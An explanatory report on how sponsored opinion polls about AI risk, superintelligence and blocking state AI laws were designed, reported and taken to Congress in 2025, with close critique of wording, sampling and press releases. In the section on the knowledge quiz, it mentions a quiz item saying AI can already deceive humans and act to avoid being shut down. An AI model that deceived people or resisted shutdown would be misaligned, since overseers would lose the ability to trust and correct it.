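# Public Opinion Polls on AI Risk as a Tool for Lobbying Congress in 2025

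## What is an advocacy poll, and why take one to Congress?

An advocacy poll is an opinion survey that an organisation pays for because it expects the answers to help it get a policy it wants. Trade associations, unions and campaign groups have long taken such polls to Congress. In 2025 the polls became a regular part of two disputes in Washington over artificial intelligence (AI). One was over whether the law should let companies build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. The other was over the moratorium, a proposal in Congress to stop the states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

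The organisations that pay for these polls, called sponsors, have quite different politics. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It organised the 2025 public statement covered in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, an article in Transformer, an AI news outlet whose publisher receives donations from the institute. The AI Policy Institute is a think tank that Daniel Colson founded in 2023 to argue for caution, and its polls are the oldest of the group. Its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, takes the same concerns to lawmakers. ControlAI, which began in Britain, campaigns for binding limits on superintelligence. Demand Progress is a progressive group that works on civil liberties and corporate power. Common Sense Media reviews films, games and apps for parents and lobbies on children's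 safety online. The Institute for Family Studies is a conservative-leaning research group concerned with marriage and family life. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, represents the industry's side.

### How a sponsor gets a survey made

The sponsor decides what to ask and drafts the questions, usually with help from a polling firm, which then finds people to answer them. For a random sample, the firm picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone in the population, such as residential addresses. An opt-in panel is made up of people who signed themselves up, often through an advertisement or a website that pays small rewards for completed surveys. A firm that polls by text message may draw phone numbers at random from a voter list or use any numbers it already has.

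The Future of Life Institute's survey of autumn 2025 mixed these methods. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette ran the survey. According to its slide deck, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm recruited 2,000 adults by text message and through a panel, and they answered online between 29 September and 5 October. The firm described all of them as "randomly selected" but did not explain how people had joined the panel, so readers cannot verify that claim. Respondents read a description of each kind of advanced AI before answering questions about it.

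The firm then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population. If 45% of respondents have a college degree, against 35% of all adults, it counts each graduate's answers as 35/45, or about 0.78, of a response and each non-graduate's as 65/55, or about 1.18. Pollsters do this for several traits at once. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan organisation that runs its own surveys, warns in *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) that adjusting for only three or four traits leaves sizeable errors; Pew typically uses twelve. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that the firm has not measured. If people who fill in online surveys for rewards are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, the weighted result will still lean towards their views.

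Finally, the sponsor chooses which results to announce. Polling firms deliver a topline, which lists every question with the overall percentage for each answer, and crosstabs, which break the answers down by party, age or region. A press release has room for perhaps five of these numbers. In Bryson Gillette's results, 83% of adults called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and majorities said the same of every other benefit on the list. The sponsor's announcement, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), led with the demand for strong regulation. The institute also published the slides, but a congressional aide who reads only the headline learns about the demand for regulation and not about the majorities who saw good reasons to develop the technology.

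### The margin of error, and what it leaves out

Nearly every poll comes with a margin of error, which measures only how far the result might have moved by chance if the pollster had drawn a different random sample of the same size. For a share *p* and a sample of *n* people, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where 1.96 is the multiplier that covers 95 samples in every 100. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters set *p* at 0.5. With 2,000 respondents, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/2,000), or about 2.2 percentage points either way. A finding of 64% would then stand for a true value between about 62% and 66%.

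Beyond a certain point, extra interviews add little precision. According to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), an explainer from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, doubling a sample of 1,000 reduces the margin of error by about one point. Small groups within a poll have much wider margins, such as 6.9 points for 200 people in a survey of 1,000. Weighting also widens the margin. Bryson Gillette's 2.2 points is exactly what the formula gives for a simple random sample, with no allowance for weighting.

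AAPOR holds that a margin of sampling error applies only to random samples, because the formula assumes that everyone had a known chance of selection, and nobody can know that chance for a panel of volunteers. In *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026) quotes the association's judgement that a sampling margin for an opt-in sample is "misleading". Sponsors print one anyway, no doubt partly because reporters expect it.

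Pew Research Center (2023) compared poll results with 28 known benchmarks, many of them government statistics. Random-sample panels missed by 2.6 points on average and opt-in samples by 5.8. Some of the opt-in error comes from people who click through without reading. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. It also discusses an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question and got 3%. Such errors most distort estimates of rare opinions and figures for young and Hispanic adults, so a striking subgroup result deserves more suspicion than a national majority.

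A question's wording can change a poll's result much more than sampling does. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43%. Question order also matters. In December 2008, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country if the pollster had just asked them about President Bush, compared with 78% otherwise. Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which is called acquiescence, so Pew prefers to make people choose between two opposing statements.

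Critics of the AI polls should therefore look at question wording more than sampling error. If a survey reports 72% on one side and 8% on the other, a sampling error of six or even ten points would not erase the majority. But a 25-point shift like the one the casualties clause produced could turn many smaller majorities into minorities, and the margin of error does not account for shifts caused by wording.

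### Opinion polls, message tests and push polls

A push poll is telemarketing disguised as research, in which callers spread a claim, usually a hostile one, to as many voters as they can reach. Critics sometimes misuse the term to dismiss any sponsored survey. AAPOR (2022) condemns push polls in a statement it first issued in 2007, and lists their signs. The caller asks only one or a few questions, all about a single candidate or issue and all strongly negative or strongly positive. The organisation behind the call gives a false name or none. It often calls many thousands of people, because its purpose is to spread the claim rather than collect answers.

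A message test is real research for a campaign. The pollster reads respondents a range of arguments, some of them harsh, to learn which ones work. The pollster also asks more than a few questions, records age, education and party, and usually interviews between 400 and 1,500 people. AAPOR accepts message tests as legitimate and judges them as it does any poll, by whether they contain false or misleading statements and whether they treat respondents fairly. An ordinary opinion poll, by contrast, tries to record what people think without first giving them arguments.

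By these signs the AI surveys are not push polls. They have modest samples and named sponsors, and the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute publish detailed results. But they do mix measuring opinion with testing messages. The Future of Life Institute's survey asked people to rate a list of benefits as reasons to build advanced AI and a list of dangers as reasons not to, and a campaign can also use such ratings to choose its arguments. This mixing does no harm as long as readers know which answers people gave before hearing the arguments and which they gave afterwards.

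### The AI Policy Institute's polls before 2025

The AI Policy Institute worked out the method two years before the disputes of 2025. It hired the polling company YouGov to question 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July 2023, and got two rounds of news from the survey by releasing the results in stages. It gave the first results to Axios, whose *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported on 9 August that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up, and that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI while 14% did not. Other outlets followed, and The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* added that the remaining 30% were unsure about the agency. The institute scheduled the answers on specific policies for Friday 11 August and published them as *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes*.

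An exclusive gives the outlet a story that its rivals lack, and gives the sponsor a full article in a publication that congressional staff read. The coverage can still be critical. Axios noted that the institute "favors a cautious approach to AI deployment" and also cited a study by the accounting firm KPMG, in which only 49% of Americans had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI. The institute's headline numbers covered support for regulation, which is a separate opinion from trust in the regulator.

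The institute was open about its purpose. Its launch announcement, AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, said that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that the institute would fill the gap. It planned to use polling to build relationships with lawmakers, establish itself as an expert on AI safety, and "pressure lawmakers to take action". Few polling companies would describe their work that way. AI Impacts, a research group, labelled the institute a "pro-caution advocacy organization" when it compared surveys from that year. A sponsor's preference does not always inflate its numbers, however. In the same comparison, the institute found 49% support for a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, while two YouGov questions about a six-month pause on some AI development found 56% and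 80%. The questions differ, and a legal ban with no end date is harder to endorse.

Soon afterwards, YouGov interviewed 1,118 voters from 2 to 6 September 2023 for a second poll, AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. YouGov asked whether regulation should aim to hold off superintelligence, an early version of what sponsors would ask in 2025. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. The article describes the goal as "delaying" superintelligence in one place and preventing it in another, which are different policies.

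Errors like this are common when people restate figures from a topline. The institute's own launch announcement puts the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe at 83% in its opening line and 86% in its list of findings. A year later, TIME reported that 82% had preferred to slow AI down in earlier polling by the institute. In the 2023 release, that figure is 72%, and 82% is the share who did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Someone may have copied the wrong line, or TIME may have meant a different survey. None of these errors changes which side had the majority, but they are a good reason for an office to ask for the topline before a member repeats a figure in public.

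TIME's article, itself an exclusive, covered a poll of 1,040 Americans from late June 2024 on the industry's favourite argument, that American rules would hand the lead to China. Seventy-five per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful option included the explanation that it would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which must have made it easier to choose. Colson told TIME that voters wanted guardrails and did not regard stopping AI development as an option. The 2025 surveys asked about prohibition directly.

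### Who reads a poll in a congressional office, and what it is for

Members of Congress rarely read a poll themselves and usually hear about it from their staff. Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) describes the jobs of these staff, based on 1,377 job advertisements. Legislative assistants draft bills, write memos and meet advocacy groups, and one assistant may cover as many as nine issues. The legislative director supervises them and briefs the member on policy. Communications staff write talking points, pitch stories to reporters and prepare the member for interviews. Legislative correspondents, mostly in entry-level posts, manage constituent mail, code it in a database and draft replies. A group with a poll to present will normally meet a legislative assistant, while a poll already in the news may reach the communications director first. Legislative correspondents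 instead see letters and calls from constituents, some spontaneous and some prompted by campaigns.

The easiest way for such an office to use a poll is as a talking point. A line like "Three in four Republicans agree" fits into an interview or a hearing statement, and a legislative assistant who covers eight other issues can check it in a minute.

A poll can also give a member of Congress political cover. A member inclined to vote against party leaders or a large industry can point to a bipartisan majority when people complain. This explains why sponsors put the party breakdown near the top. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 announcement, for example, reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Political cover helps members who already lean the sponsor's way much more than those who don't.

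An advocacy poll has the most force as a warning about re-election. National figures work poorly for this because no member faces a national electorate, so sponsors pay for polls in particular states and districts. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, from early 2026, covered ten toss-up House districts and eight states, most with competitive Senate races. In the districts, 81% of voters wanted guardrails on AI and 8% wanted no regulation. By then the institute was conducting its own polls over web panels and named no outside firm. The House poll had 2,830 respondents, and the institute gave a margin of 2.4 points for all ten districts together. If the respondents were spread evenly, each district had 283, which gives a margin of nearly six points before any allowance for weighting. That margin is too small to overturn such a lopsided result, but the 81% figure describes the ten districts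 combined, not any single member's district.

The warning also depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters compared with everything else they care about. When it launched in 2023, the institute acknowledged that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". Voters can favor AI regulation by ten to one and still choose their representative based on prices, immigration or party, in which case a member who ignores the poll loses nothing.

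## What did the 2025 surveys on superintelligence ask and find?

Most of the AI polls that sponsors took to Washington in 2025 concerned regulation in general. The Future of Life Institute went further in its autumn survey and asked whether anyone should build superintelligence, which the questionnaire called "superhuman AI". The pollster's slides give enough detail to compare the answers, and some are hard to reconcile with others.

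### What respondents read first

Few people have settled opinions about technology that does not exist yet, so Bryson Gillette described two kinds of AI system to respondents before asking about them. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". The seven examples included diagnosing patients as well as a specialist doctor and carrying out a company's business plan over several years. Superhuman AI meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Examples included inventing new technologies, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing even better AI systems.

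Both descriptions named companies trying to build the technology and ended by calling it controversial. For superhuman AI, respondents read that proponents expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks", which is fairly balanced. They also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, with no mention of researchers who doubt it. That sentence favors the sponsor's view, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded many people, since few respondents later said that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

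The survey therefore recorded reactions to fewer than 200 words of explanation on each technology, and 44% of the sample had used AI tools minimally or not at all. If the slides follow the order of the questionnaire, respondents had also rated thirteen reasons for building advanced AI and twelve reasons against it before they gave an overall verdict. The lists were about equal in length, so they probably did not push people hard in either direction. But a member of Congress who quotes the results is quoting what voters think after a short briefing, which may differ from what they would say without one.

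### Whether anyone should build it

Respondents chose one overall verdict for each technology. On superhuman AI, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it and 34% said that developers should proceed only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe, for a total of 64%. Another 16% wanted development to proceed, either through normal business processes or "as quickly as possible" (5% of all adults). Bryson Gillette classed a further 16% as ambiguous. Views on expert-level AI were milder: 17% said never, 40% said only once it is safe, and 17% wanted development to proceed.

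The pollster called everyone in the 64% "not bought in" and the people who wanted development to proceed "bought in". The first label covers both people who would welcome superhuman AI once someone has shown it to be controllable and people who would never allow it. An industry sponsor could instead combine the 34% who would accept superhuman AI after a safety check with the 16% who would accept it already, and truthfully announce that half of Americans are willing to see it built. The least disputable finding is that 30% ruled out superhuman AI for good, nearly double the share who ruled out expert-level AI.

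The slides also contain an error that understates support for development. According to the executive summary, "just under 1-in-10" adults were bought in to expert-level AI, but the later tables give 17%, so the writer may have meant one in five.

Of those who wanted superhuman AI to proceed, 66% were men, 39% were under 35 and 47% were Republicans. Those who wanted to stop it or wait were more often women and over 55, and 27% of them had never used an AI tool. Because older people vote at higher rates, the cautious group would probably make up a somewhat larger share of voters than of all adults.

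### Heavy regulation, a pause and software rules

In a separate set of questions, respondents rated several approaches to AI development one at a time, on a scale from strongly support to strongly oppose. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73% support and 12% opposition. Results were similar for regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe got 64% support.

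Support for a pause was 64%, the same as the share who would never build superhuman AI or would wait, but the two figures come from different questions. The pause covered advanced AI in general, and respondents could support it along with everything else on the list. On superhuman AI, they had to choose one answer. The two groups may not be the same people, and their overlap could be as small as 28% of the sample.

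Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support conflicting ones, and many did. Bryson Gillette ranked "regulation like software" third in total support, ahead of the pause, which implies that at least 64% supported it. American software companies don't need a government licence to release a product, so the label suggests fairly light rules. Yet at least 37% of adults must have supported both software-style rules and slow, heavily regulated development, and at least 28% both software-style rules and an immediate pause. Men and households earning over $100,000 liked the software approach best. The pause made the top three among women, households earning under $50,000 and adults without a degree.

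Some of these answers are compatible. Someone might want a pause now and heavy regulation afterwards, or think software rules are better than none. The 73% still shows that most people find strict regulation acceptable, but not that they would choose it over something milder, because nobody asked them to choose.

Some respondents who said they work in AI or machine learning gave contradictory answers. In this group, 52% supported unrestricted development, the highest share the pollster reported for any group, yet the group ranked slow, heavily regulated development first. Support for that option must therefore also have been at least 52%, so some respondents must have supported both. People in the industry may favour almost any approach that lets development continue, or some respondents may have selected "support" for every option. Nobody checked their jobs either, and part of the sample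 came from a panel, where false claims about occupation are a known problem, as Pew's nuclear submarine question showed.

### Did people misread the question about extinction?

Respondents also rated six risks as reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Two-thirds (66%) called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason and 23% called it a bad one, though the second figure is hard to take at face value.

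Some respondents may have meant that extinction is too far-fetched to count. Others may have misread the scale, which ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad". Someone reading quickly who thought extinction would be very bad could easily have chosen the wrong end.

Across all six risks, including extinction, a concentration of power and changes to human values, the share answering "bad" stayed between 22% and 24%. It would surely have varied more if people had judged each argument on its merits. On the benefits of expert-level AI, where "good" and "bad" are harder to confuse, the share answering "bad" ranged from 8% for curing diseases to 17%. The flat pattern for risks looks more like trouble with the scale than scepticism about particular risks. People who reject every argument against AI would also produce this pattern, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since only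 16% of adults wanted superhuman AI to go ahead.

If people did misread the scale, the 66% is too low, so an opponent of regulation gains nothing by raising the point. But misreading would suggest that a noticeable part of the sample answered carelessly, which would affect the results the sponsor liked as well.

The ratings also support the claim that extinction is the public's leading worry less strongly than the Future of Life Institute's announcement implies. Loss of control tied with extinction at 66%, and the lowest of the six risks scored 61%, so sampling error alone could reorder most of the list. The best-rated benefit, solving all major scientific challenges, scored 67%, and most respondents saw good reasons on both sides.

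### What people knew about AI

Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a 16-point quiz on what AI can already do. It rated 24% of them high (12 or more points), 61% moderate (8 to 11), and 15% low. Respondents with higher scores tended to be more cautious.

| Share of each group that… | All adults | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| would never build superhuman AI, or only once safe | 64% | 72% | 64% | 49% |
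| would let superhuman AI proceed | 16% | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| called extinction a good reason not to build it | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| called solving scientific challenges a good reason to build it | 67% | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| expect someone to develop it | 67% | 77% | 66% | 54% |

This result helps a campaign answer the complaint that people fear AI only because they don't understand it, but it is weaker than it looks.

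To get full marks on the quiz, a respondent had to know that AI can already deceive humans and take action to avoid being shut down. Just under half got the item on deception right, and fewer got the one on shutdown. Safety campaigners often talk about these findings. A person who has followed their warnings will therefore score higher and be more worried, so the quiz partly measures exposure to the campaigners' case.

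The other reason is that people's own estimates of their knowledge pointed the opposite way. Among those who described their knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development. Of the people who wanted expert-level AI to proceed, a third claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 40% used AI tools every day. Most of those who wanted to stop it or wait said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding. So whether informed people are more cautious depends on whether "informed" means doing well on the pollster's quiz or using the technology a lot. Self-described experts may overrate themselves, and the pollster found that their views resembled those of people who scored low on the quiz.

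The low scorers gave contradictory answers. They ranked heavy regulation first and an immediate pause second, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development. They were younger than the other groups, and 23% were Hispanic, so they resemble the people for whom Pew found opt-in surveys least reliable. A careless respondent who guessed on the quiz and then supported every proposal would land in this group. Excluding the group would raise the 64% on superhuman AI to about 66%, so careless low scorers cannot have produced that majority.

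### From the slides to the press release

The institute published its web summary on 19 October 2025 and promoted the findings that month alongside the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". The pollster sorted people into "bought in" and "not bought in". These labels closely match the statement's second condition, and the campaign needed evidence that the public had not bought in.

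The Future of Life Institute summarized the results less precisely than the pollster did. The pollster described the 34% as people who would wait for confirmation that the technology is controllable and safe. The Institute's summary instead used the phrase "scientific agreement", which is much closer to the statement than to the pollster's slides. The same sentence attached the full 64% to the wait-until-safe position and then added "or should never be developed at all", as though the 64% did not already include the 30% who held that view. The highlights at the top of the same page combine the two groups correctly.

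The institute's press contact, Hardin (2026), reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". (The institute's website now dates this October 2025 press release to March 2026.) Only 34% had chosen anything like that, and the other 30% wanted a permanent ban. The error hides that 30%, the survey's most striking number, so it hardly looks like a deliberate exaggeration. Transformer reported the split correctly.

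The description of the 5% figure changed more. In the survey, 5% was the share who wanted companies to develop each technology "as quickly as possible". The institute's highlights described it as support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", which Hardin's release shortened to "unregulated development". But the pollster had asked about unrestricted development separately, and 39% of the low scorers supported it. Low scorers made up 15% of the sample, so the supporters among them alone were about 6% of all adults. AI workers and heavy users would add more, so support for unregulated development was higher than 5%.

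Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." His 95% includes everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible", among them the roughly 11% who wanted normal commercial development, the 16% with ambiguous answers and the people who were not sure. Arguably none of them asked for a race, but not choosing an option is far from opposing it, and a member of Congress who used the line in a hearing would have trouble defending it.

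The summary's subtitle also overstates the findings, though less obviously, by describing three-quarters of adults as "preferring oversight akin to pharmaceuticals rather than industry 'self-regulation'". Respondents rated each approach separately rather than choosing between them, and the summary left out the strong support for software-style rules. It also reported that the public trusts companies much less than scientists, but not that low scorers put companies first when asked who should decide on advanced AI. The institute claimed that this was, "to our knowledge", the first large public survey on attitudes to superintelligence. That is fair for a survey of this depth, although the AI Policy Institute had asked voters a single question on the subject in 2023.

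On other points the summary was fair. The institute acknowledged that respondents saw real benefits in the technology, and it asked independent researchers to run more surveys. It aimed the release at the general public and the press and used famous signatories to attract attention. Neither Hardin's release nor the summary named a bill or a member of Congress.

### The AI Policy Institute and ControlAI

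The AI Policy Institute had asked a question about prohibition nine months earlier. It surveyed 1,228 people from 19 to 21 January 2025, around President Trump's second inauguration, for the news outlet Transformer, which published the results as an exclusive, *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Asked to choose only between a ban on developing more powerful AI systems and no regulation at all, 48% preferred the ban and 18% preferred no regulation. Support for the ban was almost identical among Democrats (47%) and Republicans (48%).

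The question did not mention superintelligence, and it gave people no moderate option. Respondents who wanted ordinary regulation had to pick the less bad extreme or decline to choose, and about a third of respondents declined. The 48% therefore reflects dislike of having no regulation, and does not show how many people would choose a ban if regulation were an option. Transformer wrote in its subheading that the public "would rather ban AI development" than go without regulation, but the question covered only more powerful systems, and 48% is not the whole public.

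The headline result came from a similar contrast between approaches to regulation. Seventy-three percent supported a package in which companies must meet safety and security standards and a government board must approve advanced models before release. Only 7% preferred a system in which all the rules fall on users, and 20% were unsure. These shares add up to 100%, so this question apparently had no middle option either, such as company standards without a board.

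Democrats and Republicans supported the package equally, at 74%, but differed over the US AI Safety Institute. When Transformer asked whether Congress should authorise the institute in law, 63% of Democrats but only 48% of Republicans said yes, and many in both parties were unsure. The institute dated from the Biden administration, which may explain part of the gap. Mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies drew 68% support and 9% opposition, and 63% would make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. Colson told Transformer that party leaders could go against their constituents, but should know that their constituents "very much want this".

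The institute's summaries can blur the difference between choosing one policy and rating several, as an earlier poll illustrates. AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, based on interviews in early June 2024, asked 1,481 voters to consider four approaches, ranging from a pause on the technology to leaving companies free. The release described this as a forced choice, but reported that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures and government certification and 24% preferred self-regulation. Those shares add up to 104%, before counting anyone who favoured a pause. Either people could support more than one approach, as they could in the Future of Life Institute's survey, or the figures come from different questions. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) set out to test forced choices under several framings.

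The institute's best-known result on superintelligence by name was still from 2023, when 63% of voters wanted regulation to aim at preventing it. Mind Matters, a technology commentary website, reported this result under the headline *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"* (2023), although it measured opinion about the purpose of regulation rather than about the technology itself.

ControlAI later used almost the same headline, announcing "New Poll: People Don't Want Superintelligence" in its newsletter on 12 March 2026, under the names of Tolga Bilge and Andrea Miotti. The newsletter had more than 121,000 subscribers, according to Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI News*, a catalogue entry that also describes a parallel campaign to build a coalition of lawmakers. The entry gives the headline and the date but no sample, question or percentage, so readers cannot check the claim from the entry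 alone. ControlAI's announcement came five months after the Future of Life Institute's and too late to influence any vote in 2025.

### Demand Progress's four questions

Demand Progress commissioned a more modest survey, which shows how much an answer depends on whether the question mentions a cost. The polling firm Bullfinch Group interviewed 2,000 adults online from 6 to 11 September 2025, including 1,700 registered voters. The published results, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), give the exact wording of four questions about AI, none of which mentions superintelligence. The title and the question codes, which all begin with DP, suggest that Bullfinch added these questions to a larger survey for several clients. If so, respondents may have answered questions on unrelated subjects first.

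Bullfinch asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, "for instance" by developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons or by blackmailing users. Among registered voters, 66% said yes, 16% said no and 18% were unsure. The question combines two very different dangers. AI-assisted weapons could kill thousands of people, while blackmail harms one person at a time and may call for a different law. Voters who worried about only one of these, or about a third danger such as fraud, could still say yes. Almost any technology "could" be used dangerously, so voters could also say yes without thinking the danger likely. A legislator therefore can't tell from the 66% which danger voters have in mind or how likely they think it is.

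The next question was whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". 79% of registered voters said yes and 10% said no. The question is clear, but it includes no drawbacks of the requirement. It leaves out who would judge the proof, how long the process might take and whether it would delay useful products.

Bullfinch then asked respondents to choose between faster AI progress with less government oversight and slower progress with more oversight. More oversight led by 57% to 24%, with 19% unsure. That 57% is 22 points below the 79% who wanted proof of safety. Some drop is to be expected when a question mentions a policy's downside, but the two questions differ in other ways too, so the tradeoff may not explain the whole gap. The 57% is the most useful figure in the survey because each option named one thing to gain and one to give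 up.

The wording of the question on liability, meaning who pays when a product causes harm, favored holding AI developers liable. One option would let people who suffer from "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" hold developers liable for damages. The other would have Congress shield AI companies from lawsuits over unintended harm, such as when an AI service helps a person make or use a chemical or biological weapon. Advocates of liability protection would not describe it with such an extreme example. Even so, 20% of registered voters chose protection, while 62% chose liability. A fair wording might have weighed liability against the risk that lawsuits drive small developers out of business, which would probably have narrowed the gap.

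All the figures above are for registered voters. Among all adults, each was three points lower: 63% saw dangerous uses, 76% wanted proof of safety, 54% chose oversight over speed and 59% chose liability. Demand Progress published both sets but used the registered-voter figures in its announcement, which is reasonable for a message to politicians. The Future of Life Institute's survey covered all adults, so comparisons with it should use the all-adult figures.

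Demand Progress published *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) in Washington on 6 October. The press release targeted Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had recently introduced a measure that, according to Demand Progress, would let AI companies bypass federal safety rules. It set the group's survey beside results from the Institute for Family Studies, Pew and Gallup, so that readers who distrusted a progressive group's poll would see similar findings from a conservative sponsor and two established research organisations. Emily Peterson-Cassin, Demand Progress's policy director, accused "Big Tech and their lackeys in Congress" of ignoring the public.

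Bullfinch did not ask about Cruz's bill. Voters who want more oversight would probably dislike a bill presented as an escape from safety rules, but respondents never read a description of it or heard Cruz's reasons for it. Bullfinch did not ask about his earlier proposal, the moratorium, either. Demand Progress had also campaigned against the moratorium, and other sponsors polled voters on it directly.

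## Why did polls on blocking state AI laws reach opposite results?

The House of Representatives passed the moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill. It would have banned, for ten years, state and local laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (Brendan Rascius, *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*, Mahoning Matters). Overriding state laws with a federal law is called preemption. After the Senate removed the moratorium that summer, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual military spending bill. On 11 December, the president issued an executive order with the same aim (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*).

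Between May and December, sponsors polled voters at least seven times on attempts to block state AI laws. In five of the polls, 52% to 59% of voters sided with the states. In the other two, both for TechNet, about three-quarters preferred a single national policy.

Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) came first. It reported results from Echelon Insights' interviews with 1,022 voters. Echelon's co-founder, Kristen Soltis Anderson, is a well-known Republican pollster, which may have helped with a Republican Senate. YouGov polled for the Institute for Family Studies in June, for *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), and again in November, for *Poll*. Late in November, Tavern Research interviewed likely voters for Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025).

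The polling company Morning Consult conducted both of the industry's surveys, TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) in June and TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) in November. It then polled for the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of the largest technology companies, and the results, in the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), went against preemption.

| Sponsor and firm | Interviews (2025) | Sample | Sided with the states | For blocking states, or for one national policy | Unsure |
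|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, Echelon Insights | 20–22 May | 1,022 voters | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| TechNet, Morning Consult | 3–4 June | 2,065 registered voters | 29%, then 24% | 71%, then 76% | no such option |
| Institute for Family Studies, YouGov | 18 June | 763 voters from 2024 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, YouGov | released 21 November | on request only | 57% | 19% | 24% |
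| TechNet, Morning Consult | 22–24 November | 1,978 registered voters | 29%, then 25% | 71%, then 75% | no such option |
| Demand Progress, Tavern Research | 24–25 November | 2,257 likely voters | 52% | 35% | 12% |
| Tech Oversight Project, Morning Consult | 17–19 December | 1,800 registered voters | 57% | 24% | 18% |

The polls' questions differ far more than their methods, and sampling error is too small to explain the split. The share siding with the states differs by around 30 points between TechNet's polls and the others, while the smallest sample with a published size, YouGov's 763 voters in June, has a margin of error of about 3.5 points by the usual formula. The methods are also too similar to explain the gap. Morning Consult and Tavern both polled online and weighted by 2024 vote, although Morning Consult's June weights covered nine traits and Tavern's only five.

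### The case against blocking the states

The June question for the Institute for Family Studies was the plainest. YouGov asked whether people supported or opposed congressional legislation that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", with four degrees of support and opposition and a "not sure" option. Strong opponents were the largest group, at 36%, and strong supporters the smallest, at 7%. YouGov gave no argument for either side, so respondents didn't hear the one that supporters of the moratorium would have made first, that Washington would eventually write its own rules. YouGov also didn't mention that the Senate had by then changed its version to let states keep regulating if they gave up federal broadband money.

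In November YouGov asked about Congress "adding a provision to a military spending bill" to block state regulation. Opposition was 57%, compared with 55% in June. The new question left out the ten-year period and mentioned the defence bill, so respondents could now object to how the block would be passed as well as to the block itself. Opposition hardly changed, so either the defence bill mattered little or the two changes cancelled out.

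The Institute for Family Studies counts a September survey among its three polls on preemption, but the survey asked voters what Congress should prioritize. *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports that voters preferred making chatbots safer for children, by nine to one, over legislation to "advance and subsidize" the AI industry, with preemption as an example. Someone with no view on state laws could easily choose children's safety over subsidies.

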